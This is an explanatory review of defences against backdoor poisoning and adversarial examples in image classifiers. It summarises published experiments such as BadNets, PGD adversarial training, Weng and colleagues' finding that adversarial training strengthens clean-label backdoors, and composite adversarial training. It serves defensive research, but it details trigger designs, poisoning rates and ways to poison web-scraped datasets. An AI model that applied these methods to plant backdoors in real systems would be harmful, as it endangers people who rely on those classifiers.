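# Jointly defending neural networks against backdoor poisoning and adversarial examples

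## Backdoor poisoning, adversarial examples and how defences are scored

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list. A training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers inside it, until its answers mostly match the labels on a large set of pictures. In backdoor poisoning, an attacker alters some of these training pictures so that the trained network contains a hidden rule of the attacker's choosing. With adversarial examples, the attacker instead makes small changes to the pictures the network receives after training. Most defences address only one of these attacks. A joint defence is a method, or a combination of methods, that aims to withstand both.

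### One classifier, two attacks

A traffic-sign classifier is vulnerable to both backdoor poisoning and adversarial examples. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated backdoor poisoning on a network that distinguishes stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs, using a dataset of 8,612 pictures of American traffic signs. They added copies of some training pictures with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on the sign, and labelled the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The network trained on this mixture classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on clean data. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

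The yellow square is the trigger, the speed-limit class is the target class, and the learned link between them is the backdoor. This is dirty-label poisoning because the attackers changed the labels of the stickered pictures. A buyer who tests the network on held-out pictures will probably notice nothing, since none of them carries the sticker. However, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9% when the trigger was the yellow square, and to 76.3% when it was a picture of a bomb, drops that were hidden in the average accuracy.

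An attacker can fool a network without tampering with its training. For example, they can take a photograph of a stop sign, compute a faint pattern that pushes the network towards a wrong answer, and add the pattern to the photograph. A person still sees a stop sign. The perturbation budget limits how strong the pattern may be. With the common budget of 8/255, each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8 in either direction.

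In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples in two ways. A backdoor trigger sends arbitrary images to the same class, while an adversarial perturbation is made for one image and fails on others. An attacker also has to alter the model to insert a backdoor, which an adversarial attack doesn't require. The second distinction holds up better because the first has exceptions. Gu and colleagues already mention universal perturbations, single patterns that fool networks without backdoors on many images, and some later backdoors use a different trigger for every image.

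### Adversarial training and PGD

The standard defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples that the training program generates afresh as it goes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one optimisation problem. Let θ stand for the weights, x for a picture, y for its label and S for the set of changes δ that the budget allows. The loss L is a number that grows as the network's prediction gets worse. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average *worst* loss small:

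min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the allowed change that increases the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the trainer approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the budget around x and computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel value. It then moves every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls any value that has left the budget back to its edge. It repeats this several times:

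xᵗ⁺¹ = Π [ xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ]

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and Π is the pulling back. The trainer then updates the weights on the resulting picture. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, and the case for it is empirical. When restarted 100,000 times around individual test pictures, it reached final losses that clustered tightly, without outliers, though a better attack could still exist.

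Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean pictures. Their wide CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of clean test pictures correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network classified 45.8% correctly under a 20-step PGD attack and 56.1% under a weaker one-step attack, so a robustness figure means little unless the attack is specified. These numbers are from 2017, and later methods improve on them.

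Adversarial training assumes that every label y in its objective is correct, which is a problem when the training data may be poisoned. If the data includes a stop sign with a sticker on it, labelled "speed limit", the model is trained to classify that sign robustly as a speed limit. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2023) therefore warn in *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* that adversarial training may be ineffective against poisoning-based backdoors, and in some settings it even strengthens them.

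### Kinds of trigger

The sticker is the simplest kind of trigger. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that implements 20 backdoor attacks and 32 defences. It sorts attacks by how the trigger looks and by whether the attacker must control only the training data or the whole training process.

Three of the most common attacks require access only to the training data. BadNets, the sticker attack, uses a patch of a few pixels as its trigger. Blend, from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), mixes a whole second image k, such as a cartoon, into the picture x with a small weight α, giving α·k + (1 − α)·x. In the paper's face-recognition tests, 115 blended pictures in a training set of about 600,000 were enough to make the model identify more than 80% of triggered faces as the target person. SIG, from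 *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019), adds faint stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave across the width of the picture, v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m), where j is the column, m the number of columns, f the number of waves and Δ their strength.

SIG is also a clean-label attack. The attacker adds stripes only to pictures that already belong to the target class, so a person who inspects the data sees speed-limit signs labelled "speed limit". The attacker must alter many more pictures, however, because the network can recognise those signs without the stripes and has little reason to rely on them. In their tests on German traffic signs, Barni and colleagues altered 20% of the target class, and in many cases they still needed stronger stripes at test time than in training. It matters whether such a percentage is a share of the target class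 or of the whole dataset. The poisoning rate is a share of the whole dataset, so with sixteen classes of roughly equal size, altering 20% of one class gives a poisoning rate of about 1.25%.

The remaining attacks assume somebody who trains or retrains the model and then passes it on:

- The Trojan patch of Liu, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, begins with a finished model. The attacker tunes the pixels of a small patch until they strongly excite a few chosen neurons, then retrains the model to connect those neurons to the target class, using stand-in pictures reconstructed from the model in place of the original training data.
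- Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bend the whole picture slightly and smoothly, and add no new content to it. Their German traffic-sign model classified 98.97% of clean signs correctly and sent 98.78% of warped signs to the target class.
- Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, train a second network that draws a different trigger for each picture. On the same signs the attack succeeded 99.84% of the time, yet when a sign carried the trigger made for another picture, the model still classified it correctly 96.80% of the time.

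### Three points at which to fight a backdoor

A defender can act before, during or after training, and each choice requires something different.

Poisoned-data filtering happens before training and requires access to all the training data. The defender looks for samples that behave unlike the rest of their class. One well-known method trains a preliminary model, records its internal activations for every sample, and splits each class into two clusters. The stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit" may form their own cluster, which the defender removes.

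Resistant training happens one stage later. The defender has the same untrusted data and must also control the training procedure, including the loss and the optimisation algorithm. These methods usually replace ordinary training with several steps that separate suspicious samples from clean ones while the model learns.

Backdoor removal takes place after training. It needs the finished model and, in most methods, a small set of correctly labelled clean pictures. In their BackdoorBench experiments, Wu and colleagues gave 5% of the training data to methods based on fine-tuning. The defender may fine-tune the weights on the clean pictures or prune neurons that stay inactive on them. Some support for pruning comes from Gu and colleagues' traffic-sign networks, in which three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer responded only to triggered pictures. Careless retraining is not enough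 to remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network classified only 61.6% of triggered Swedish signs correctly, against 74.9% of clean ones.

Anyone who downloads a finished model can defend it only after training, and most research concerns defences of this kind. In *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) classified nearly 60% of the defences as post-training and 33% as in-training. Pre-training and hybrid methods were each rare. They think this balance is a mistake because post-training defences start only after the attack has succeeded.

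Wu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 from 0.1% to 10% and found that defences based on filtering mostly did worse as the rate rose, probably because more poisoned samples slipped through. When models were repaired by fine-tuning, the backdoor survived better as the rate rose to a certain point, then much worse beyond it. They tentatively explain this using one attack that they examined closely. At a 5% rate, the backdoored model already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning hardly changed the weights. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and the weights changed more. A repair method tested only against heavy poisoning can therefore seem more effective than it is.

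### The three scores

Evaluating a joint defence requires at least three numbers. Suppose a traffic-sign model is tested on 1,000 pictures, 100 of which show speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures that the model classifies correctly. If it gets 910 right, its clean accuracy is 91%.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated adversarial attack and perturbation budget. For example, if a tester runs PGD with a budget of 8/255 on 1,000 images and the model classifies 470 of them correctly, its robust accuracy under that attack is 47%.

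Attack success rate is the share of triggered pictures that the model assigns to the target class. A lower rate is better. The tester puts the sticker on the 900 pictures that do not show speed-limit signs. If the model calls 27 of them speed limits, the rate is 3%. The tester must exclude the other 100 pictures because they do show speed-limit signs. If they were included and the model correctly recognised 95 of them, the rate would be 122 in 1,000, or 12.2%, even though the backdoor had not changed.

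These scores can come apart in every direction, as three more invented models on the same test show.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD, 8/255) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on poisoned data | 870 of 1,000 (87%) | 460 of 1,000 (46%) | 882 of 900 (98%) |
| Ordinary training on well-filtered data | 940 of 1,000 (94%) | 0 of 1,000 (0%) | 9 of 900 (1%) |
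| Heavy defence against both attacks | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |

The first model resists small perturbations but fails whenever the sticker appears. The second no longer has the backdoor, but anyone who can run PGD can defeat it. The third has poor clean accuracy, so it can only do well on robustness relative to other defended models. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker is free to leave a picture unchanged. A robust accuracy of 45% is close to what Mądry and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10, but a sign reader that is wrong half the time is useless. In an extreme version of this failure, they found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave the same class for every picture. A network that always answers "stop" would have an attack success rate of zero for the speed-limit target.

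A low attack success rate also doesn't mean that the model classifies triggered pictures correctly. It may keep a stickered stop sign out of the target class but still label it a warning sign. Wu and colleagues therefore report the share of triggered pictures that the model assigns to their true class, which they call "robust accuracy". In the literature on adversarial examples, the same term means accuracy under adversarial attack, so the two figures are not comparable.

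Their combined score, the defence effectiveness rate, has a similar limit. It adds the fall in attack success rate to 1, subtracts any fall in clean accuracy, and halves the result. If the second model in the table had started with an attack success rate of 98% and the same clean accuracy, it would score 0.985 out of 1 despite having a robust accuracy of zero.

### Why one defender meets both attacks

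The two attacks require different kinds of access, and a developer who collects training data from the public web and then opens the model to the public gives attackers both.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two ways to poison training data. The content at a web address can change between when a dataset's provider lists it and when a developer downloads it, so an attacker can take over expired domains and replace what they host. An attacker can also edit a crowd-sourced site such as Wikipedia just before somebody takes a snapshot of it. With these methods, outsiders could poison a substantial part of a dataset at reasonable cost. Abad and colleagues mention a cruder method for traffic signs, which is to put stickers on real stop signs and hope that the photographs end up in a training set.

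On the input side, an attacker needs only to submit a picture. An attacker who knows the trigger can add it, and one who doesn't can compute a perturbation, even without the model's weights. When Mądry and colleagues computed PGD perturbations on a separately trained copy of their robust CIFAR-10 network, the original's accuracy fell from 87.3% to 64.2%. With direct access to the weights, the same seven-step attack reduced it to 50.0%. The person who poisoned the data and the person who sends the perturbed picture may be strangers, and the developer cannot know in advance which of them will attack.

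## How adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor

Adversarial training on poisoned data can make a backdoor stronger. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, poisoned three image datasets and trained one network normally and another adversarially on each. The trigger worked far more often on the adversarially trained networks.

### A weak attack that became strong

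Weng and colleagues deliberately used a weak form of clean-label poisoning. They pasted a small patch into the bottom-right corner of images from the target class and left the labels unchanged. The patch was 3 × 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 21 × 21 pixels on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Stronger clean-label attacks use a second network to make the trigger easier to learn, but that step might have interfered with the adversarial training.

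The adversarial training used PGD with five steps and a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On MNIST, it used ten steps and a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The reported poisoning rate is 5%. CIFAR-10 has ten equal classes, so 5% of the dataset is half of the target class. On ImageNet, a whole class is only about 0.1% of the data, so the 5% cannot be a share of the dataset. The poisoned images there also make up half of the target class, or about 0.05% of all images.

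| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 17.2% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.8% | 93.4% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.0% | 0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 79.3% | 48.9% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 72.4% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 55.5% | 18.4% | 65.4% |

The ImageNet result is the most worrying because the backdoor hardly worked after ordinary training, so a developer might reasonably have ignored it. With adversarial training, the model classified about two thirds of the images containing the trigger patch as the target class. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor was already a problem after ordinary training, and adversarial training made it almost perfectly reliable.

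In the paper's published NeurIPS (2020) reviews, one reviewer objected that five to ten steps of PGD are too few to measure robustness properly. The robust accuracies are therefore probably somewhat too high, but this doesn't affect the attack success rates. Another reviewer found it unrealistic that an attacker would control half of a class.

Adversarial training still strengthened the backdoor when the attacker poisoned fewer pictures, which weakens the second objection. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 target class poisoned (1% of the training set), the attack succeeded 15.2% of the time after ordinary training and 88.9% after adversarial training, a wider gap than before. On ImageNet, poisoning a tenth of the class gave success rates of 0.6% and 20.8%, a narrower gap than before. When Weng and colleagues shrank the CIFAR-10 patch to a single pixel, the attack succeeded 31.1% of the time after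 ordinary training and 69.8% after adversarial training. Placing the patch in a random corner made little difference to the adversarially trained network.

### Other routes to robustness

The effect occurs with more than one form of adversarial training. In their supplementary experiments, Weng and colleagues replaced the cap on each pixel's change with a cap on the overall size of the perturbation, and the backdoor attack's success rate on ImageNet still rose from 3.9% to 54.1%. The effect also persisted when they doubled the number of filters in each layer. Training against a weaker, one-step attack raised the backdoor's success rate on ImageNet to only 18.8%.

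They also tried interval bound propagation (IBP), a training method that provides certified robustness. IBP starts from the full range of values each pixel could take within the budget, rather than searching for a bad perturbation. It then computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each value in the network. If the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case these ranges allow, no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction. Training adjusts the weights to improve these worst cases.

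On MNIST, IBP certified 84.1% of test images but raised the backdoor attack's success rate from 36.3% to 92.4%. On CIFAR-10, the attack already succeeded 99.9% of the time after ordinary training, so Weng and colleagues reduced the poisoning rate to 0.5% to leave room for an increase. At that rate, IBP raised attack success from 81.8% to 100% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.7% to 50.8%. A certified network can still have a backdoor because the certificate covers only changes within the perturbation budget, and the backdoor patch is far outside it.

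The IBP baseline also shows how much the architecture matters. IBP doesn't scale to very deep networks, so this test used a different network from the main experiment. With ordinary training, that network learned the backdoor more reliably from 0.5% poisoning than the main CIFAR-10 network did from 5%.

Two of their results fit poorly with a strict trade-off. Both involve denoising layers, which smooth a network's internal activations. On CIFAR-10, adding these layers without adversarial training gave an attack success rate of 99.6% and a robust accuracy of zero, so the backdoor grew stronger with no gain in robustness. On MNIST, combining the layers with adversarial training gave a robust accuracy of 90.6% and an attack success rate of only 20.8%. Evidently, a network can be robust to small perturbations without learning the patch very well.

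In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) later repeated the clean-label patch attack on CIFAR-10 with only 0.5% of the data poisoned. Attack success again rose with the training budget up to 12/255, but it fell at larger budgets, so they call the earlier findings incomplete. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024), a theoretical paper, cautiously sums up five empirical studies, saying that models made robust to certain adversarial attacks "may become more vulnerable" to backdoors.

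### Why a patch benefits

Weng and colleagues attribute the effect to the kinds of features each type of training favours. An invented numerical example illustrates the argument.

Suppose pictures of cats contain a faint texture that raises certain pixel values by 5 on a 0–255 scale. No person would notice it, but it predicts the label, so ordinary training uses it. Under adversarial training with a budget of 8, PGD can lower those pixels by 8. The net shift is then −3 instead of +5, which counts as evidence against "cat". A network that relies on the texture therefore has a high loss, so training reduces the weight on it.

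Now suppose the attacker has put a white patch on half of the cat pictures, and the patch raises the pixels under it by 200. PGD can reduce this to 192, which hardly weakens the signal. Since the patch appears only on cats, it is a reliable clue that survives adversarial training.

As with the striped traffic signs of the SIG attack, an ordinary network can classify the poisoned cats correctly without the trigger patch. Adversarial training stops the network from relying on brittle features, which makes the task harder, as the drop in clean accuracy suggests. Using the patch therefore reduces the training loss more than it would in ordinary training. When someone puts the patch on a picture of a dog, it can then outweigh the remaining evidence for "dog".

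*Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) takes the attacker's side and uses the same competition, between a trigger and the genuine features of a class, to explain why many clean-label attacks fail under ordinary training. Its experiment added adversarial noise, with budgets up to 16/255, to every training picture to weaken the genuine features. A model trained on these pictures still had high accuracy on clean ones, so the genuine features remain strong competitors to a trigger.

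The explanation also implies that dirty-label attacks gain less from adversarial training. If a picture of a dog carries the patch and the label "cat", the patch is the only good clue to that label, so the network already learns it under ordinary training. Weng and colleagues' dirty-label patch succeeded 100% of the time on ordinarily trained networks for CIFAR-10 and 98.1% of the time for ImageNet, so adversarial training could hardly raise the success rate.

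They have little direct evidence for the cause. They computed saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a prediction, for one clean and one poisoned ImageNet picture. The adversarially trained network's maps followed shapes that a person would recognise, while the ordinary network's did not. One NeurIPS reviewer accepted that the phenomenon was real but thought the explanation too weak because it rested on an image example. The published meta-review suggested a narrower claim, that robust models rely on different features and so more readily pick up triggers that are consistent with the class. This is probably the best way to state the result.

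### Testing the explanation on other backdoors

Weng and colleagues' channel trigger seems at first to contradict their explanation. It sets the blue value of every pixel in a small region to zero, and they describe it as non-robust because it relies on fine pixel-level detail that means little to a person. Yet adversarial training raised its success rate too, from 33.5% to 72.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.1% to 16.4% on ImageNet.

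The conflict may come from two meanings of "robust". A person may hardly notice the missing blue, but lowering a blue value from 120 to 0 changes it by fifteen times the perturbation budget of 8, so PGD can restore it only to 8. The channel trigger is therefore quite stable under the perturbations used in training. A trigger faint enough for PGD to erase would be a better test, and Gao and colleagues found that adversarial training suppresses some whole-image triggers.

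Theoretical work on spurious features partly supports the explanation. These features correlate with a label in the training data but aren't part of what defines the class. A trigger is a spurious feature planted by an attacker. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) analyses linear regression on data with separate core and spurious features. With a limit on the overall size of the perturbation, adversarial training increased the model's reliance on the spurious features. With a separate limit on each value, as in the 8/255 budget, reliance increased only if the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones. A bright patch plausibly meets that condition.

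However, the condition does not always hold. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) finds that perturbations with a limit on each value can reduce reliance on spurious features when these features correlate with the labels but do not dominate them. The perturbations can also do so under extreme correlation if the core features are easy to learn. Neither analysis covers backdoors in deep networks, but together they suggest that adversarial training may not strengthen every trigger.

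Experiments with different kinds of backdoor gave consistent results. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) studied semantic backdoors, in which a whole category of natural pictures serves as the trigger. For example, they added pictures of fruit and vegetables to the "horse" class of CIFAR-10 so that the model classified fruit as horses. They trained some models normally and others adversarially, with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that is harder to withstand than a short run of PGD.

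The semantic backdoors survived adversarial training but did not grow stronger. When Berta and colleagues planted one in each of the ten classes, the average attack success rate was 86% in normally trained models and 70% in models adversarially trained at 8/255. Clean accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 93% to 80%, so the network seems to have learned the fruit about as well as it learned an ordinary class. We would expect this from the robust-feature explanation, since photographs of fruit contain brittle features as well as stable ones. The comparison is imperfect because the adversarial training also used a million generated pictures for each of the two source datasets.

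Adversarial training can even weaken "natural" backdoors, which are patterns that act as triggers though nobody planted them. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined five adversarially trained ImageNet models. In models with small training budgets, one search method consistently found natural triggers that worked more than 70% of the time. At the largest budget, it found only a pattern too big to count as a trigger. The protection was partial, because a different search method still found a trigger with 60% success in a fairly robust model. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy.

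### Filtering and repair on robust networks

Weng and colleagues tested three methods that deal with the backdoor separately from adversarial training. Two filter the data beforehand, and one repairs the network afterwards.

The first filter, spectral signatures, uses an auxiliary network trained on all the data. The defender records the network's internal activations for every picture in a class, finds the directions in which they vary most, and removes the pictures furthest from the average. The second filter, activation clustering, is the method from the previous section that splits each class into two clusters. Weng and colleagues made filtering easier by specifying the target class for the first filter and, for the second, removing whichever cluster actually contained more poisoned pictures.

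The repair method, Neural Cleanse, is applied to a network after training. The defender searches for a small pattern that makes the network assign pictures of any kind to one class, and treats it as a reconstruction of the trigger. The defender then fine-tunes the network on pictures that carry the pattern but have other labels, so that the network learns to ignore it. Weng and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on both the patch and a complex watermark spread over the picture.

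| Defence and trigger | Dataset | Dirty labels, ordinary training: attack success before → after | Clean labels, adversarial training: attack success before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures, patch | CIFAR-10 | 100% → 98.9% | 99.9% → 97.1% |
| Spectral signatures, patch | ImageNet | 98.1% → 0.1% | 65.4% → 58.7% |
| Activation clustering, patch | CIFAR-10 | 100% → 0.7% | 99.9% → 97.5% |
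| Activation clustering, patch | ImageNet | 98.1% → 0.1% | 65.4% → 11.9% |
| Neural Cleanse, watermark | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% → 39.3% | 92.7% → 1.2% |
| Neural Cleanse, watermark | ImageNet | 96.3% → 39.8% | 49.7% → 4.0% |

On CIFAR-10, 81.6% of the pictures that spectral signatures removed from the dirty-label data were poisoned. With clean labels and adversarial training, 50.1% were poisoned, about the same as random removal would have achieved, since half of the target class was poisoned. At poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5%, 10.6% and 5.2% of the removed pictures were poisoned, compared with about 10% and 5% for random removal. Activation clustering did no better than chance at any of the three rates.

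On CIFAR-10, even the higher detection rate did not prevent the backdoor. The poisoned images that escaped the filter still produced a backdoor with 98.9% success in the ordinary network, so the defence failed on this dataset even without adversarial training.

The one apparent success for a filter on an adversarially trained network, activation clustering on ImageNet, is misleading. Weng and colleagues found that the network recognised only 8% of genuine pictures of the target class with the filter, compared with 38% without it. They think the filter removed so many good pictures that the network rarely predicted the class, with or without a trigger.

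Neural Cleanse showed the opposite pattern. It often fails to reconstruct complex triggers from ordinary networks, but it recovered a recognisable part of the watermark from the adversarially trained ImageNet network. Weng and colleagues therefore suggest combining adversarial training with Neural Cleanse as a quick way to defend against both attacks. However, they report only attack success rates for the repaired networks, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning reduced clean accuracy or undid some of the adversarial robustness.

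A larger problem with all of these comparisons is that Weng and colleagues changed the type of label and the type of training together, so the cause of the difference is not isolated. Clean labels alone could explain the filters' failure. A stop sign labelled "speed limit" still produces many of the activations of a stop sign, so it stands out among speed-limit signs. A real speed-limit sign with a sticker on it is much less likely to stand out. Separating the two causes would require running the filters on clean-label poisoning with ordinary training and on dirty-label poisoning with adversarial training. The first was certainly feasible on CIFAR-10, where the clean-label attack already succeeded 64.1% of the time.

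A better-controlled comparison exists for detection, where the defender only has to decide whether a finished model contains a backdoor. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) applied the same eight attacks under ordinary training and under adversarial training with a small budget of 2/255. Half of the test models were clean, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the attacks sent all triggered pictures to a single target class, Neural Cleanse correctly classified 55.0% of the ordinary models and 49.4% of the adversarially trained ones, averaged over five datasets. The accuracy of MM-BD, a newer detector, fell from 79.3% to 62.1%.

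These results do not directly contradict Weng and colleagues, who measured how well Neural Cleanse repaired networks they knew to be backdoored. But in practice, a developer has to decide whether a network needs repair and which class is the target. If Neural Cleanse can't distinguish backdoored robust networks from clean ones, the proposed combination is less useful than the drop from 92.7% to 1.2% suggests.

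Adversarial training weakens some detectors much less. Mirzaei and colleagues' own method, TRODO, measures how much small perturbations can raise a model's confidence on images that belong to none of its classes. The increase tends to be larger in backdoored models. Adversarial training protects a network mainly around images like its training data, so this difference largely remains, and TRODO's accuracy fell only from 90.7% to 87.3%.

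Berta and colleagues found a case in which adversarial training made backdoor detection easier. They measured the distance between a suspect model's outputs and those of a small pool of reference models. On CIFAR-10, this method classified 26 of 28 normally trained models correctly and all 28 adversarially trained ones. K-Arm, which searches for small triggers much as Neural Cleanse does, classified 19 of the normally trained models correctly but only 14 of the adversarially trained ones, the number expected from guessing. However, the distance method requires the defender to have the clean training data, know exactly how the model was trained, and train the reference models first.

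## Choosing perturbations that suppress the trigger

Weng and colleagues trained mostly against small changes to pixel values, with one perturbation budget for each dataset. Gao and colleagues varied both the kind of perturbation and the budget in the 2023 journal version of their study. They found that adversarial training can prevent a backdoor if it uses a kind of perturbation that damages the trigger.

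They poisoned CIFAR-10 with six attacks and trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on each version. Three of the attacks use patch triggers: BadNets, with a 3 × 3 checkerboard; the Trojan patch; and the label-consistent attack, a clean-label method that adds adversarial noise to the poisoned images to make the network rely more on small patches in the corners. The other three use whole-image triggers: Blend, which overlays a faint cartoon; SIG, which adds stripes; and WaNet, which warps the image. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.5% for BadNets, which they ran with clean labels, to 5% for Blend and WaNet.

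### Changing pixel values and moving pixels

Against the BadNets patch, pixel perturbations backfired up to a budget of about 12/255, where the attack success rate was 100% and clean accuracy was about 80%. The success rate fell to nearly zero only around 16/255, where clean accuracy was about 70%. This drop is hard to explain by erasure of the patch, since changing pixel values by 16 out of 255 leaves a black-and-white patch almost intact.

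Spatial adversarial training worked much better. Its inner attacker moves pixels slightly, choosing the shifts that raise the loss most, rather than editing their values directly. With a budget of 0.025, the attack success rate was close to zero and clean accuracy was about 85%. The budget limits how far the transformation's parameters may differ from those that leave the picture unchanged. If positions run from −1 to 1 across the picture, as they usually do in image software, 0.025 is 0.4 of a pixel's width on a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 picture.

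Gao and colleagues conjecture that such shifts distort the patch, and even a small shift could do so. For example, a row of the checkerboard has values 0, 255, 0, 255. If every pixel takes its value from a point 0.4 of a pixel to the right, the software mixes neighbouring values, and the row becomes 102, 153, 102 and so on. This reduces the contrast from 255 to 51, whereas PGD with a budget of 8 could reduce it only to 239. In most of a natural photograph, neighbouring pixels are similar, so the same shift changes little, which may be why spatial training reduces clean accuracy relatively little.

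Whole-image triggers behave the opposite way. Blend, at a weight of 0.1, moves each pixel a tenth of the way towards the cartoon's value. If a pixel is 120 in the picture and 200 in the cartoon, the trigger adds 8. A pixel budget of 4/255 can halve that change, and a budget of 8/255 can remove it. Shifting pixels by less than one pixel width, however, leaves both a large cartoon and a stripe pattern recognisable.

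| Attack | Training against pixel changes | Training against spatial shifts |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | Attack success 100% at 12/255; near 0% at 16/255, with about 70% clean accuracy | Near 0% at 0.025, with about 85% clean accuracy |
| Blend (whole image) | Near 0% at 4/255, with about 87% clean accuracy | Backdoor survives even at 0.1 |
| SIG (whole image) | Near 0% at 12/255, with about 78% clean accuracy | Backdoor survives |
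| WaNet (whole image) | Suppressed easily | Suppressed easily |

Spatial training also suppressed the Trojan and label-consistent backdoors. WaNet is the only attack that both kinds of training stopped. Its trigger is a slight warp, so spatial perturbations can plausibly undo it. Gao and colleagues call WaNet fragile and suggest that attack designers test whether their attacks survive training as well as whether people notice them.

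These results depend on how strong the attack is. When Gao and colleagues gave Blend's cartoon trigger a weight of 0.2, pixel training at 8/255 substantially reduced the attack success rate but did not eliminate the backdoor. For dirty-label BadNets, they needed a spatial budget of 0.075 to handle most poisoning rates, and even that budget failed when the attacker poisoned 10% of the data.

### Random noise is a poor substitute

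Generating adversarial examples takes a lot of compute because each one requires several extra passes through the network. Random perturbations take almost none, so Gao and colleagues tested whether they would suppress the trigger as well. On Blend, adversarial training at 4/255 gave a clean accuracy of about 87% and an attack success rate below 5%. Random perturbations had to be four times as large (16/255) to lower clean accuracy to the same level, and the attack success rate was still 30.96%.

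Matching the two methods on clean accuracy makes this a fair control, because otherwise a defender could claim that more noise would have worked. In their 2022 preprint, Gao and colleagues ran a similar comparison for spatial shifts against BadNets. The attack success rate was 45.0% with random shifts and 3.0% with adversarial shifts, at similar clean accuracies (83.7% and 84.2%, respectively).

The difference makes sense for a trigger that covers the whole image. Random changes strengthen the trigger at some pixels and weaken it at others, so much of their effect averages out. PGD moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss. Suppose a picture of a dog carries the cartoon and the label "cat". Once the network has begun to use the cartoon as evidence for "cat", raising the loss means removing the cartoon, so the trainer doesn't need to know that it is there.

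### Composite adversarial training

A developer who doesn't know which trigger to expect cannot choose between pixel changes and spatial shifts. Gao and colleagues propose composite adversarial training for this situation, which applies both to every training image in three steps.

1. **Spatial step.** Let w list the position from which each pixel takes its value, let γ be the list that leaves the picture unchanged, and let T(x, w) be the redrawn picture. The program searches for the worst list within the spatial budget εₛ, w* = arg max L(θ, T(x, w), y) subject to ‖w − γ‖∞ ≤ εₛ. It then mixes this list with a random one, τ, using a weight β: w̃ = β·w* + (1 − β)·τ. The shifted picture is x′ = T(x, w̃).
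2. **Pixel step.** Starting from x′, the program searches for the worst pixel perturbation δ* within the budget ε. It mixes this with a random perturbation v of the same size, which gives x″ = x′ + β·δ* + (1 − β)·v.
3. **Update.** The program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on x″, using whatever label the dataset supplies.

The random parts are meant to recover clean accuracy. With β = 0.8 and a pixel budget of 4/255, an adversarial change of +4 stays at +4 if the random change is in the same direction and falls to +2.4 if it is in the opposite direction. In separate tests of the pixel and spatial perturbations, β = 0.9 raised clean accuracy by one or two percentage points and hardly affected the backdoor. At β = 0.6, the perturbations mostly stopped suppressing the backdoor.

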